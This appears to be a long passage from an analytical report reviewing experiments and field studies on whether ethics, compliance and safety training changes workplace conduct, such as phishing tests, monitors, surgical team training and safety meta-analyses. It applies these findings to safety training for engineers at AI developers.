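The email raised people's ratings of their own compliance by 0.16 standard deviations in the first week, but this effect had vanished by the second. The pledge did not change people's ratings of themselves. It appeared to raise their ratings of colleagues by 0.22 standard deviations, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the state of the pandemic. The posters raised ratings somewhat in the first week of display. The amount of hand sanitiser used, the only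 objective measure, hardly changed, and by week 12 people's ratings of their own compliance were no different from those in week 1.

The measures may have had little room to improve compliance, because staff rated their own at 6.2 out of 7 on average. An AI developer whose engineers already consider themselves careful would face the same problem. The timing also matters for companies that survey staff on whether they feel able to raise concerns, as the EU's Code of Practice suggests. A survey in the week after a course might record an effect that is gone by the next week, even though the engineer may not face a difficult release for another six months.

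### Training for people who click

The largest experiment concerns phishing, the use of email to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated attacks on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who each received one fake email a month.

The organisation randomly divided its staff into five groups of roughly 3,950. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link in a fake email saw a training page. The page gave either general advice or advice on the email the person had just fallen for, and it was either plain text or an interactive exercise. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

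On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group, a real but small effect. With the invented figures used earlier, a safety course that raised the share of serious faults engineers notice by the same amount, from 60% to 61.7%, would raise the share of faults that change a release from 6.3% to 6.5%.

The choice of email mattered far more than the training. A message about the vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8% of recipients, compared with 1.8% for one about resetting an Outlook password. If the organisation had trained everyone and sent the vacation message before the course and the password message after it, the click rate would have fallen from about 31% to 2%, and the course would have seemed very effective. But the untrained group's rates for the same two messages were 31.0% and 1.6%, so a similar drop would have occurred without any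 training.

AI products probably vary at least as much as these emails do. If a company released an agent with wide permissions before a course and a spelling tool after it, engineers would raise fewer concerns about the second product regardless of what they had learned. Without a comparison group, an evaluator could mistake this drop for an effect of the course.

An effect of this size also takes a very large sample to detect. Ho and colleagues calculated that about 2,700 people per group would be enough to detect a five-point difference. The sample needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a 1.7-point difference takes almost nine times as many observations. UC San Diego Health collected that many by testing thousands of people every month. Many AI developers have too few engineers to do the same, and they have far fewer releases than engineers.

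Only employees who clicked saw the training, so it reached few people in any one month. Employees who passed one test could still fail a later one. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, and hundreds failed the eighth test after passing the first seven. A developer that sent only teams with a recent incident to a safety course would similarly miss teams that could have an incident later.

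People completed the training in only 24% of visits to the training page, and more than half of all visits ended within 10 seconds. People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who were given one of these exercises but did not complete it. For the plain-text pages, the odds of clicking rose by 18.5% with each additional page a person completed.

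These results don't establish that interactive training works or that plain text does harm, because people decided for themselves whether to finish, and only those who kept clicking could complete several pages. Ho and colleagues argue that if the careful people were simply the ones who finished, those who finished the plain-text pages should have done better too. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because finishing an exercise meant answering every question, while finishing a text only meant pressing a button at the bottom. People finished the general exercise in 16% of visits and the general text in 33%, so those who finished the exercise may well have been a more diligent group.

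Employees also had to take an annual security course, which is closer to what most AI developers offer. There was no untrained group for this course, so the researchers compared employees by how long ago they had taken it. Those who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. This comparison would not detect a permanent benefit, because nearly everyone would have it. But earlier studies found that what people learn about security fades within one to five months, so if the course worked, recent participants should have clicked less often than the rest. The result gives AI developers that rely on an annual course reason to worry.

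### Changed attitudes, unchanged conduct

In *The mixed effects of online diversity training*, Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019) measured both what people said after a course and what they did months later. A large global organisation invited 10,983 employees to take an online course on inclusive leadership, and 3,016 began it. The researchers randomly assigned these volunteers to a course on gender bias, a course on bias in general, or a placebo course of the same length and style on listening and psychological safety (the sense that one can speak up without being punished). The training took a little over an hour.

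At the end of the course, participants who had learned about bias reported more supportive attitudes towards women than the comparison group did. The differences in attitudes and intentions ranged from about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the comparison group to between the 56th and 59th percentile. Some participants may just have given the answers they thought were expected.

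The behavioural measures are more convincing, because employees had no obvious reason to connect them with the course. Three weeks after recruitment for the course ended, the organisation invited staff to nominate colleagues for informal mentoring over coffee. Three weeks later it asked them to recognise a colleague's excellent work, and after 14 weeks to spend 15 minutes on the phone with a new employee. The researchers counted how many women people nominated or recognised, and whether they were as willing to talk to a woman as to a man. Across all participants, the course had no significant effect on any of these three measures.

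Some groups did respond to the course on bias. For every five women in the United States who took it, one additional woman received an invitation to coffee. The trained women often invited senior colleagues, which suggests that the course prompted them to look after their own careers. Men's behaviour, which the organisation presumably most wanted to change, changed little. Groups that had been less supportive of women generally showed the largest changes in attitude, but behaviour changed most in groups that were already supportive.

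Safety training could easily follow this pattern. Engineers who already worry about a product might learn how to raise a concern and then raise it, while sceptics agree with the course in a questionnaire but don't change how they work. If the people who set the release date are sceptics, the course may have little influence on deployment decisions. The experiment also included only volunteers, about 27% of those invited, so it cannot show how the rest would have responded to a compulsory course.

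An AI developer could copy the measurements more easily than the course. It could look at the file permissions engineers grant an agent in ordinary work three months after the course, instead of asking them at the end whether they would restrict its access.

### Better scores through concealment

Even a measure of behaviour can mislead if people know what the evaluator is looking for. *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2024) studied bid-rigging, an illegal practice in which companies that appear to compete for a contract have secretly agreed who will win it. The researchers told some Japanese firms that their bidding might be rigged, then applied a statistical test for bid-rigging to the firms' later bids.

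Kawai and Nakabayashi found evidence that the warned firms went on colluding and changed their bids to hide it. After the warning, the test was less able to rule out honest competition among these firms, so anyone with only the test results would have concluded that the warning had worked.

Engineers at an AI developer have launch dates to meet, and a strict review can delay them by weeks. This gives them a reason to avoid one, even though most would not deliberately hide a danger. At Microsoft, for example, employees' answers about a product determine which requirements it must meet. Suppose that 40 of 100 products trigger the strictest requirements before a safety course and only 25 do so afterwards. The evaluator could not tell from these numbers whether the engineers had made 15 products safer or had learned which answers lead to more work.

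To tell the two apart, somebody outside the teams would have to inspect a random sample of products and compare them with the answers. This is also a reason not to judge a course by a score its participants can influence.

### Documentation for machine learning engineers

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested datasheets, which engineers consult while they work, rather than a course they take beforehand. A datasheet explains why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and what it is suitable for. Machine learning engineers, only some of whom had a datasheet, thought aloud as they examined unfamiliar data for a facial recognition task.

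Engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often, and they relied on it heavily to work out what a problem involved. In the anti-bribery experiment, by contrast, reading the policy made no difference. This may be because a datasheet describes the data an engineer is working with, whereas an employee has to remember a policy and recognise, perhaps months later, that it applies. But the two studies differ in so many other ways that this is a guess.

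The result is encouraging about whether engineers notice faults, which is the first step towards changing a release. But Boyd did not study the engineers at a company, where they would have had to raise the problem with a manager. People who know that a researcher is listening may also look harder for problems than usual. If the datasheet states that nobody asked the people in the photographs for permission, the reader has little left to discover, so the benefit depends on the datasheet being honest.

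There appear to be few experiments with AI practitioners, so it is hard to know how far the finding extends. A similar document for AI agents might list the tools an agent can use and the faults found in earlier versions. A company could test it fairly easily by giving it to some reviewers and not to others.

### Were the courses too weak?

A defender of safety training could object that these experiments found weak effects because the training was weak. Most participants received little training, as the table shows.

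| Study | What people received | When the researchers measured the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Koebis and colleagues | A policy of 1 to 19 pages | After reading |
| McNamara and colleagues | A short code of ethics and a link to the full text | In the same questionnaire |
| Ho and colleagues | A web page after each click, which most people closed within 10 seconds | Monthly for eight months |
| Chang and colleagues | One online course of about an hour | At the end and up to 20 weeks later |
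| Arroyos-Calvera and colleagues | Emails, a pledge and posters | Daily for 12 weeks |

Some of the researchers agree with the objection. Chang and colleagues doubt that a single short course can have strong and lasting effects on behaviour, and they recommend testing programmes that run for weeks or months. Ho and colleagues accept that a live instructor who responded to each person's misunderstandings might achieve much more than a web page. They also point to laboratory studies that had better results. Volunteers in those studies gave the training their attention, in one case for 15 minutes.

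Companies commonly use short texts and online courses. If a developer presents the completion rate of an annual online course as evidence of safety, experiments with short online courses are the relevant test of that claim. The developer can't defend its course by saying that a better one might work.

It is also unclear whether more training would help. In the phishing experiment, people who had spent more time in total on the training pages were no less likely to click later. Ho and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Daniele Lain and others in which training did no better than emails warning of consequences for failing future tests. That suggests the training worked mainly as a reminder. A developer could easily send a reminder before each release review instead of once a year.

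The objection is much stronger for training that resembles the job. Microsoft's threat-modelling workshops, for example, taught engineers a skill they can apply to their next product. None of these experiments tested anything similar, so their results give little reason to expect the workshops to fail and none to expect them to succeed. Microsoft could have tested the workshops by randomly choosing which teams attended first and comparing their threat models with those of the teams still waiting.

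## Company records of misconduct before and after training

Many companies keep records of who took which training course and who was later accused of misconduct. Researchers can combine these records to study real conduct over several years, which most experiments do not cover. However, few companies assign training at random. Managers usually decide who takes it, so trained and untrained staff may have differed from the start.

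*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Soltes, 2018) cites a survey of compliance officers in which 70% of firms tried to measure the effect of their compliance programmes. Only half of those firms, about 35% of the total, were reasonably confident that they were measuring it properly. Soltes proposes using data from hotlines, courses and disciplinary procedures instead of completion rates. Outside researchers could do this work, but according to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021), a Columbia Law School site, they struggle to get access to the people who know about actual misconduct. Companies worry about confidentiality and legal liability, and AI developers probably would too.

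### Inferring an effect without random assignment

Suppose a company trains its sales department but not its purchasing department. Allegations of misconduct in sales fall from 50 a year to 35. In purchasing they fall from 50 to 45, perhaps because the company hired more auditors that year. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the course with preventing 15 allegations. Subtracting the change in purchasing gives a smaller effect:

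(35 − 50) − (45 − 50) = −10.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that allegations in the two departments would have changed by the same amount without the course. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the departments followed similar trends in earlier years. Companies can also train departments at different dates, as some hospitals have done, to allow several comparisons.

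The method can still fail if managers send trainers to sites that have just had a bad quarter. For example, a site that normally has 10 allegations a quarter might have 16 in one quarter, receive a course, and then return to 10. Allegations would have fallen by 38% even though the course had no effect. Comparing the site with one that had an ordinary quarter would not reveal the mistake.

### Allegations at one multinational

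In the dissertation *Does Compliance Training Decrease Corporate Misconduct?*, Park (2020) matched a large multinational's training records to its records of misconduct allegations. This is closer than most research to the question an AI developer would ask, because it links ordinary company courses to what employees allegedly did afterwards.

Park found that in-person courses had an effect, but found no evidence that video courses did. The effect lasted only two months. Park concludes that training can work when employees pay attention, but that it raises their awareness only temporarily. Training also worked less well where employees had stronger economic reasons to misbehave, such as high performance pressure or weak public enforcement of the law.

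The dissertation's abstract gives neither the number of employees nor the size of any effect, so it is not enough to judge whether the in-person courses were worth their cost. If misconduct was rare, even a large percentage reduction might prevent only a few cases.

Finding no evidence that video courses have an effect also doesn't show that they have none. As a made-up example, suppose in-person courses cut allegations by 20% and video courses cut them by 10%, each with a margin of error of 15 percentage points either way. Only the in-person result would be statistically significant, but the difference between the two formats would be 10 points with a margin of about 21, so video might be just as good. Park's estimates may separate the formats more clearly.

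A run of bad luck before the courses is unlikely to explain the in-person effect. If trainers had arrived after unusually bad months, allegations would have dropped to their normal level and stayed there, but the effect Park found disappeared. Its short duration limits the benefit to the company but makes it easier to believe that the courses caused the change.

Two months is short compared with the year between an AI developer's annual courses. In the invented example used earlier, engineers raised half of the serious faults they noticed, and 6.3% of all serious faults changed a release. If a yearly course permanently increased the share they raised to 70%, 8.8% of serious faults would change a release. If the increase lasted only two months of each year, the average share raised would be 53.3%, and 6.7% of serious faults would change a release. The developer could get much more from the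 same course by holding it a few weeks before each major release.

### When more reports are a good sign

Park's measure depends on people making allegations, and a course can change how readily they do so. Suppose a company has 100 cases of misconduct a year and staff report 30% of them. After a course, the number of cases falls to 80, but staff report 50% of them because they now know where to report it. Reports rise from 30 to 40 even though misconduct has fallen by a fifth.

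Training can change the share of problems that staff report as well as the number that occur, which is the reporting effect. Suppose staff reported 30 of 100 problems before a course, and the course cut the number of problems to 80. If staff then report more than 37.5% of those 80, reports will rise above 30 and the course will look harmful even though it reduced misconduct. A bad course can also look useful. If it dwells on the penalties for false accusations, staff may report only 20 of an unchanged 100 problems, and managers will see reports fall from 30 to 20.

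If Park's in-person courses also encouraged reporting, misconduct fell by more than allegations did. Increased reporting could also make the courses' effect on misconduct appear to last only two months. Misconduct might stay 20% lower while staff gradually became more willing to report it, until allegations returned to their original level. It seems more likely that staff forgot the training, because they probably remember the reporting channel best just after hearing about it.

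The largest study of internal reports supports the view that heavy use of a company's hotline can be a good sign. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 US listed companies. According to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, companies with more internal reports had fewer government fines and lawsuits, and the amounts involved were smaller. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that a high number of reports reflects management's effort to deal with problems before they become lawsuits.

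That is plausible, but the study does not show that more reporting at a badly run company would reduce its lawsuits. Good managers may both encourage reports and avoid breaking the law, in which case the reports do not prevent the lawsuits. *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, from Ethical Systems, a group that promotes research on business ethics, mentions that the data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems. The group also points out that when a hotline receives few reports, employees may consider reporting futile. An AI developer whose staff submitted no concerns about a major model should therefore find out why before treating that as a good sign.

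To separate fewer problems from more reporting, a company needs a second count that does not depend on reports. It could have auditors inspect a random fifth of its projects. In the example, they would find about 20 of the original 100 problems, and staff would already have reported 6 of those. After the course they would find 16 of the 80, including 8 that staff had reported. Dividing the number of reports by the share of audited problems that staff had already reported recovers the true totals:

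30 ÷ (6/20) = 100 before the course, and 40 ÷ (8/16) = 80 after it.

The calculation assumes that auditors are as likely to find an unreported problem as a reported one. It fails if people hide problems from auditors, as the warned firms in the bid-rigging experiment apparently hid their collusion. Chance would also make estimates based on numbers as small as 6 and 8 very rough.

### An exam with less ethics

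A rule change sometimes divides people into groups almost as randomly as a lottery. In the United States, people who want to sell investment advice must pass licensing exams, including the Series 66. Until 2010, 80% of its questions covered rules and ethics and 20% covered technical subjects such as capital markets. The split then became 50–50. Advisers took one version or the other depending on their exam date, and few are likely to have planned their careers around the change.

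Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers who had passed different versions of the exam but worked for the same employer in the same location and year. They also accounted for qualifications and experience (MIT Sloan, *Can ethics be taught?*, 2019). Their data covered nearly 1.2 million financial representatives and advisers from 2007 to 2017.

Advisers typically pass after about five years in the industry, so the comparison could include two people at the same branch in 2014, each with ten years' experience, who had passed in 2009 and 2011. Comparing them removes much of the influence of the branch, its managers and the state of the market, but the adviser with the older exam had also held the qualification for longer.

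Advisers who had passed the older exam, which covered more rules and ethics, were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct in a given year than those who had passed the newer one. The official records used in the study include minor oversights, such as failing to tell a customer about a risk, as well as forgery and theft. Kowaleski and colleagues found a similar pattern for fraud, theft and deception. They take this as a sign that the exam changed what advisers considered acceptable, since advisers would know without it that theft is forbidden.

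The result is more encouraging than those of most of the randomised experiments, even though the comparison was demanding, since both groups studied ethics and one only studied more of it. Candidates also had a strong reason to pay attention because they needed to pass. An AI developer could give engineers the same reason by requiring them to pass an exam before they may approve a safety test or grant an agent wide permissions, rather than showing them a video they can play while answering email.

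But the least experienced advisers responded most. *Study finds ethics can be taught* (Sutherland, 2020), an article about the research, reports little or no effect on advisers who had already engaged in misconduct in their previous role. The exam also had less effect at firms where misconduct was common. The stronger response among inexperienced advisers would be a reason for an AI developer to teach safety to new engineers in their first weeks. It also suggests that training may have less effect on release decisions, because the executives who make them are usually among the most experienced people in the company.

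Advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely to leave employers during a scandal. At Wells Fargo, where staff had opened millions of fake accounts, they were the most likely to leave after the scandal broke in 2016. Across the industry, departures of these advisers in one year predicted a scandal at the firm the next year. Sutherland suggests that employees often see early signs of wrongdoing.

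If safety training has a similar effect at an AI developer, some engineers may respond to a reckless release by resigning instead of arguing against it. The company would then lose the people most likely to object next time, and an evaluation that followed only the staff who stayed would miss the training's effect on those who left.

The researchers did not measure whether the newer exam improved the financial advice customers received. It may have, since candidates had to learn more technical material. AI developers face the same trade-off, because an engineer who spends a day on reporting rules cannot spend that day learning to test an agent's permissions.

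### Monitors inside companies

Companies caught breaking the law sometimes have to accept much closer supervision than a course or exam provides. US prosecutors may agree not to pursue a company if it admits responsibility and reforms, and some of these agreements require it to pay for a corporate monitor. The monitor is an outsider, often a former prosecutor, who works on site, investigates what went wrong and checks whether the company is carrying out its ethics and compliance programme.

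*Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) examined 193 such agreements with listed companies from 2001 to 2019. About a third of the agreements required a monitor. While the monitor was on site, companies with one committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than those with an agreement but no monitor. The average company in the sample had 46 violations over the period, so the researchers estimated the difference at 8 to 12 violations. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

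The comparison group is well chosen because the companies without a monitor had also just been through a scandal and promised to reform, so a general tendency to behave better after getting caught would affect both groups. But prosecutors did not assign monitors at random. They imposed them more often after severe offences and less often on companies that had disclosed the wrongdoing themselves. Gallo and colleagues found no significant difference in violations between the groups before the agreements, and the result held when they matched companies on their characteristics and on the text of the agreements. The policies of successive presidents, which had little to do with the companies themselves, also influenced who got a monitor.

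Another possible explanation is that regulators scrutinized monitored companies less. The researchers checked environmental inspections and found no evidence of a reduction. This makes the explanation less likely for environmental violations, but other agencies may still have paid less attention.

How the monitors reduced violations is less certain. The researchers used machine learning to score how executives talked about ethics and compliance in the unscripted part of calls with investors. The scores improved while a monitor was in place and fell back after the monitor left. Based on a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed the drop in violations to this change in norms. But executives under supervision have good reason to sound ethical, and the supervision may have reduced violations directly.

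Monitors are also expensive, costing about 2% of a company's net income by the researchers' estimate. Monitored companies innovated less, as measured by patents, and this continued after the monitor left. For a developer, a temporary improvement in safety would not be worth a lasting slowdown, though patents are an imperfect measure of useful research.

The results suggest that a compliance programme may depend on someone with authority checking that people follow it. They do not show that AI developers need monitors, since most have no criminal case to settle. A developer with both a safety course and outside audits could measure how much the audits contribute by ending them in some departments while keeping the course.

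### Why the studies disagree about lasting effects

The most optimistic finding on persistence comes from *Is Formal Ethics Training Merely Cosmetic?* (Warren, Gaspar and Laufer, 2014), which studied a bank's employees before and after it introduced formal ethics training. Two years after a single session, employees still observed less unethical behaviour than before the training, had stronger intentions to behave ethically, and thought the bank managed ethics better. The bank's norms had also improved. The importance of the bank's stated values rose too, but this gain had disappeared after the second year.

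| Study | What people received | What the researchers measured | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | In-person compliance courses | Allegations of misconduct | Two months |
| Kowaleski and colleagues | A licensing exam with more rules and ethics | Officially recorded misconduct | Apparently years |
| Gallo and colleagues | An on-site monitor | Violations of the law | Until the monitor left |
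| Warren and colleagues | One ethics training session | Indicators of the bank's ethical culture | Two years for most indicators |

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Employees' intentions and perceptions can improve while their conduct stays the same, as in the experiment on diversity training. The result for observed unethical behaviour is harder to dismiss. A course that teaches people to recognise misconduct should lead them to notice more of it, so if they report seeing less, this suggests either that conduct improved or that they gave the answers they thought the bank wanted.

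The bank comparison is also the weakest of the four because it is only before-and-after, and a bank's managers, bonuses and staff can all change in two years. A good new chief executive could have produced the same lasting improvement. Park's effect is harder to explain this way because it appeared and then disappeared, and few other changes at the company would have done so at the same times.

The difference may also be real. The bank's employees were taking their first formal ethics training, while a large multinational has probably trained most of its staff before. A first course may establish what the company expects, and later ones may only remind employees of it. That would also fit the licensing exam, which had its largest effect on newcomers. If so, a young AI company might gain a good deal from its first serious course and much less from the fifth annual repeat. None of the four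 studies tested this directly, and the exam result is an average over several years, which could hide some fading of the effect.

The records from Park's company are the better evidence about the effect of an established annual course. They document alleged conduct instead of opinions, and they are consistent with the phishing study, in which a recent annual security course made no visible difference.

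### Incentives and release pressure

Training competes with the company's incentives. *Wells Fargo Scandal Gets Banks To Ask Employees What Makes Them Proud* (2016), a Reuters story in Fortune, reported consultants' estimates that American banks were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on building a culture of integrity. Wells Fargo staff under pressure to meet sales targets still opened accounts that customers had not asked for. One scandal does not show that these programmes achieved nothing, because there might have been more scandals without them. But it is consistent with Park's finding that training worked less well under high performance pressure.

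Ethical Systems' *The Ethics ‘‘Fix’’* summarises a survey of 974 employees that seems to contradict this. Formal measures such as ethics training and advice hotlines were associated with less deception only where informal pressure to break ethical standards was strong. Where the informal culture was already ethical, the formal measures made little difference.

The two findings can both be right. Where nobody feels pressure to deceive, there is little deception for a course to prevent. Under moderate pressure, a course may persuade undecided employees not to deceive. Under extreme pressure, employees may lose their bonus or job if they follow the training. The studies also measured different kinds of pressure, informal pressure from colleagues in one and demanding sales targets in the other. The survey compared different employees instead of following the same ones through a course, so companies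 with serious problems may also have differed in other ways.

Conditions at an AI developer close to a release resemble Park's high-pressure setting in some respects. The team has a deadline, a competitor may release first, and employees who own shares may gain if the product succeeds. Public enforcement is also fairly weak. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies that face its main duties.

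The comparison is poor in other respects. Most compliance courses are meant to prevent acts that the company forbids and that often benefit the employee. An engineer who leaves a filter too weak usually breaks no law and gains little personally. Many AI engineers also worry about the risks of their own products, so they may need less persuading than a salesperson with a quota. However, safety training requires them to speak up, which is harder than refraining from misconduct and may cause a delay that affects the whole team.

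Release pressure probably weakens the effect of safety training, more by discouraging engineers from raising concerns than by making them less likely to notice faults. The day before a launch, an engineer can spot a dangerous permission as easily as two months earlier, but telling a manager about it is much harder. If this is right, a developer would gain more from protecting people who delay a launch, or from not tying bonuses to launch dates, than from another hour of teaching about risks.

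A developer could test this by giving a course to randomly chosen teams, some two weeks from a launch and others four months away, and comparing its effect on the two groups. It should classify the teams by the launch dates planned before the course. Otherwise, a team that found a serious fault and postponed its launch would move into the low-pressure group, and the course would seem to have failed under pressure even though it had worked.

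## Safety training in hospitals, aviation and industry

The best evidence that training can change what happens on the job comes from surgery. From 2006, the US Veterans Health Administration trained its operating room staff to work as teams. Deaths after surgery then fell further in the trained hospitals than in hospitals still waiting for the training. But the programme involved much more than a course. Reviews of safety training in other fields have also found it far easier to improve workers' knowledge than to reduce accidents.

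### Surgical team training

*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) describes a programme in which each hospital spent two months preparing, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthesiologists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another when they saw a safety risk, to recognise warning signs, and to step back and reassess a situation.

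Trained hospitals also had to introduce briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards, using checklists they adapted to their own needs. In a briefing, the team reviewed the patient and the equipment, and anyone could raise a concern. Over the following year, the trainers interviewed each hospital's team by phone four times to coach them and ask how many operations had included a briefing. Teams said briefings had revealed, for example, that a patient was taking blood thinners or that an operation needed extra equipment.

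The VHA introduced the programme in stages over two years. Regional directors ranked the available dates by how ready their hospitals were, and logistics determined the rest of the schedule. The trainers did not have the hospitals' death rates at the time, so they could not have started with hospitals that had an unusually high death rate the year before. However, hospitals that were ready for training may have improved without it.

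Neily and colleagues analysed 182,409 operations at 108 hospitals, counting deaths within 30 days.

| | 74 trained hospitals | 34 hospitals not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 operations, before | 17 | 15 |
| Deaths per 1,000 operations, after | 14 | 14 |
| Change in death rate | −18% | −7% |

By the difference-in-differences method, the training prevented about two deaths per 1,000 operations:

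(14 − 17) − (14 − 15) = −2.

### Did the training cause the fall?

The trained hospitals started with a higher death rate, and both groups finished at 14. Some of the trained hospitals may have had an unlucky first year and then returned to normal. The researchers therefore compared hospitals with similar starting death rates, complication rates, size and complexity. The decline was still about 50% greater in the trained group.

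The result depends a good deal on that matching. A rough calculation from the published margins of error for the unmatched groups suggests that the death rate fell by 12% more in trained hospitals than in untrained ones, with a 95% confidence interval from a 25% larger fall to a 4% smaller one. The researchers also compared different years for the two groups. They used 2007 and 2008 death rates for the 32 hospitals trained in the 2008 fiscal year, but 2006 and 2007 rates for the untrained hospitals. If something else reduced deaths across the VHA in 2008, the reduction would look like an effect of the training.

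Deaths fell by a further 0.5 per 1,000 operations with every quarter a hospital spent in the programme, which is the strongest support for a causal effect. Over a year that comes to two deaths per 1,000 operations, the same as in the simple comparison. Hospitals that held briefings more widely also had fewer deaths, though well-run hospitals may both hold more briefings and lose fewer patients. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011) also found fewer complications, but it used data from the same programme, so it is not independent confirmation.

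Other surgical studies are less clear. The review *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* covers an experiment by Duclos and others that randomly assigned groups to team training. Deaths fell with and without training, with no significant difference between the two. The results were compatible with anything from a 62% reduction in the odds of death to a 72% increase, so they neither confirm nor contradict the VHA result. In another study in the review, by Forse and others, deaths fell from 2.7% to 1% after team training but had risen to 1.5% a year later.

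*Data-driven coaching to improve statewide outcomes in CABG* reports the most dramatic figure, a 61.7% fall in deaths after heart bypass surgery in Brazil following training and coaching. This was a before-and-after study, and the VHA's untrained hospitals also improved, which is a good reason not to attribute the whole Brazilian decline to training.

### Crew resource management

The VHA adapted its course from crew resource management, which teaches crews to share information, cross-check each other's work and speak up to a superior. Airlines developed it after several crashes in the 1970s in which crew members noticed a problem but failed to make the captain act on it. *Simulation-based education for building clinical teams* explains that trainees usually hear a lecture or hold a discussion, practise in a realistic simulation, and then review their performance with a skilled facilitator,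 often with a video recording.

Airline accidents are so rare that an airline can hardly tell whether its safety training prevented any, so researchers have mostly relied on questionnaires. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* describes a New Zealand study in which cabin crew understood each other's roles better after the training. Joint sessions, where pilots and flight attendants solved in-flight emergencies together, were particularly useful for reducing barriers to communication. The equivalent at an AI developer would be an exercise that engineers do together with the executives who approve releases.

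Hospitals have more outcomes to count than airlines, but few researchers have counted them. *Effectiveness of classroom based crew resource management training* (Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues, 2011) found the hospital evidence inconclusive because studies had weak designs and rarely observed staff directly. The evidence on behaviour has since improved. *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments*, a review from February 2026, found reliable gains in learning and behaviour. In one of the reviewed studies, trauma teams completed resuscitations 16% faster after training, but none of the reviewed studies measured deaths or complications.

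A survey can also miss a real change in behaviour. *Systematic review of the characteristics of brief team interventions to clarify roles* includes a controlled study of a four-hour course for operating room teams. Observers saw better communication and briefings among the trained teams, but a survey on safety culture found no difference. The diversity training experiment found the reverse, so an AI developer that only surveyed its staff could miss a real change in behaviour or infer one that had not happened.

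### Pooled reviews of workplace training

A pooled review, or meta-analysis, combines the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. The best-known one on safety training is by Burke, Sarpy and colleagues (2006), in *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods*. It covers 95 studies with 20,991 participants and sorts training by how actively people take part:

- least engaging: lectures, pamphlets and videos
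- moderately engaging: programmed instruction and feedback on performance
- most engaging: hands-on practice, and watching a correct demonstration before copying it

All three kinds of training improved behaviour. More engaging training led to greater knowledge and fewer accidents, illnesses and injuries. In a follow-up covering 113 studies, Burke (2011) reports that where the hazards were severe, hands-on and simulation training was considerably more effective than lectures or web courses.

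The studies in the 2006 review did not assign workers at random. Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2011) reviewed only randomised trials in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, and were much less optimistic about injuries. They found 22 trials, and the better ones gave strong evidence that training changed behaviour but insufficient evidence that it reduced injuries, illnesses or symptoms.

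The evidence from Robson and colleagues leaves open whether training prevents injuries. In the largest trial behind the finding on health, Danish researchers randomly assigned 201 farms to either a safety inspection and a one-day course, or neither. The estimated benefit for injuries was 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to +0.31. Robson and colleagues had set 0.15 as the smallest effect on health that would count as sufficient, so the trial could not rule out a useful benefit.

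They also found too little evidence to confirm that hands-on training works better. The Institute for Work & Health's *Effectiveness of OHS education and training* (2010), a summary of the same review, reports that the few direct comparisons covered single sessions and found only small differences in behaviour. Hands-on practice may still be better over several sessions, but these results give an AI developer little reason to expect one interactive workshop to achieve much more than one lecture.

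Two newer reviews cover more studies. The table gives average effects in standard deviations, except for Robson and colleagues, who reported medians.

| Review | Knowledge or learning | Behaviour | Safety or health outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robson and colleagues | 2.52 (two trials) | 1.09 | −0.04 |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.52 for following rules, 0.25 for voluntary efforts | Too few studies |
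| Bisbey and colleagues | 1.18 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

*How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* (Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) draws on 157 studies. The average effects would move a worker from the middle of an untrained group to about the 88th percentile in learning, the 73rd in behaviour on the job and the 60th in safety outcomes. Effects were generally weaker when training was meant to protect people outside the workforce. Safety training at an AI developer mostly has that purpose, so its effects may be smaller than these averages.

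*The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes* (Hutchinson, Luria and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes following safety rules from voluntary efforts, such as promoting a safety programme or taking the initiative to improve conditions. Training had a smaller effect on voluntary efforts, and raising an unwelcome concern before a release is closer to these than to following rules. The effect on voluntary efforts was 0.13 in high-risk industries, which was not distinguishable from zero, and 0.74 in low-risk ones. It is unclear which figure applies to an AI developer, where engineers run little personal risk but the product may be dangerous to others.

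### Why effects shrink

In Kirkpatrick's terms, training affects learning most, behaviour less and results least. A test at the end of a course covers what participants have just heard. To use that knowledge at work, they also need an opportunity, enough time and a manager who does not object. Whether an accident happens also depends on equipment, staffing and luck.

Suppose a course changes behaviour only through learning, and each standard deviation of improvement in learning improves behaviour by half a standard deviation. A learning effect of 1.18 would then produce a behaviour effect of 0.59, close to the 0.61 that Bisbey and colleagues found. If the effect roughly halved again between behaviour and outcomes, the effect on outcomes would be about 0.3. This is only a rough check because the averages come from partly different studies.

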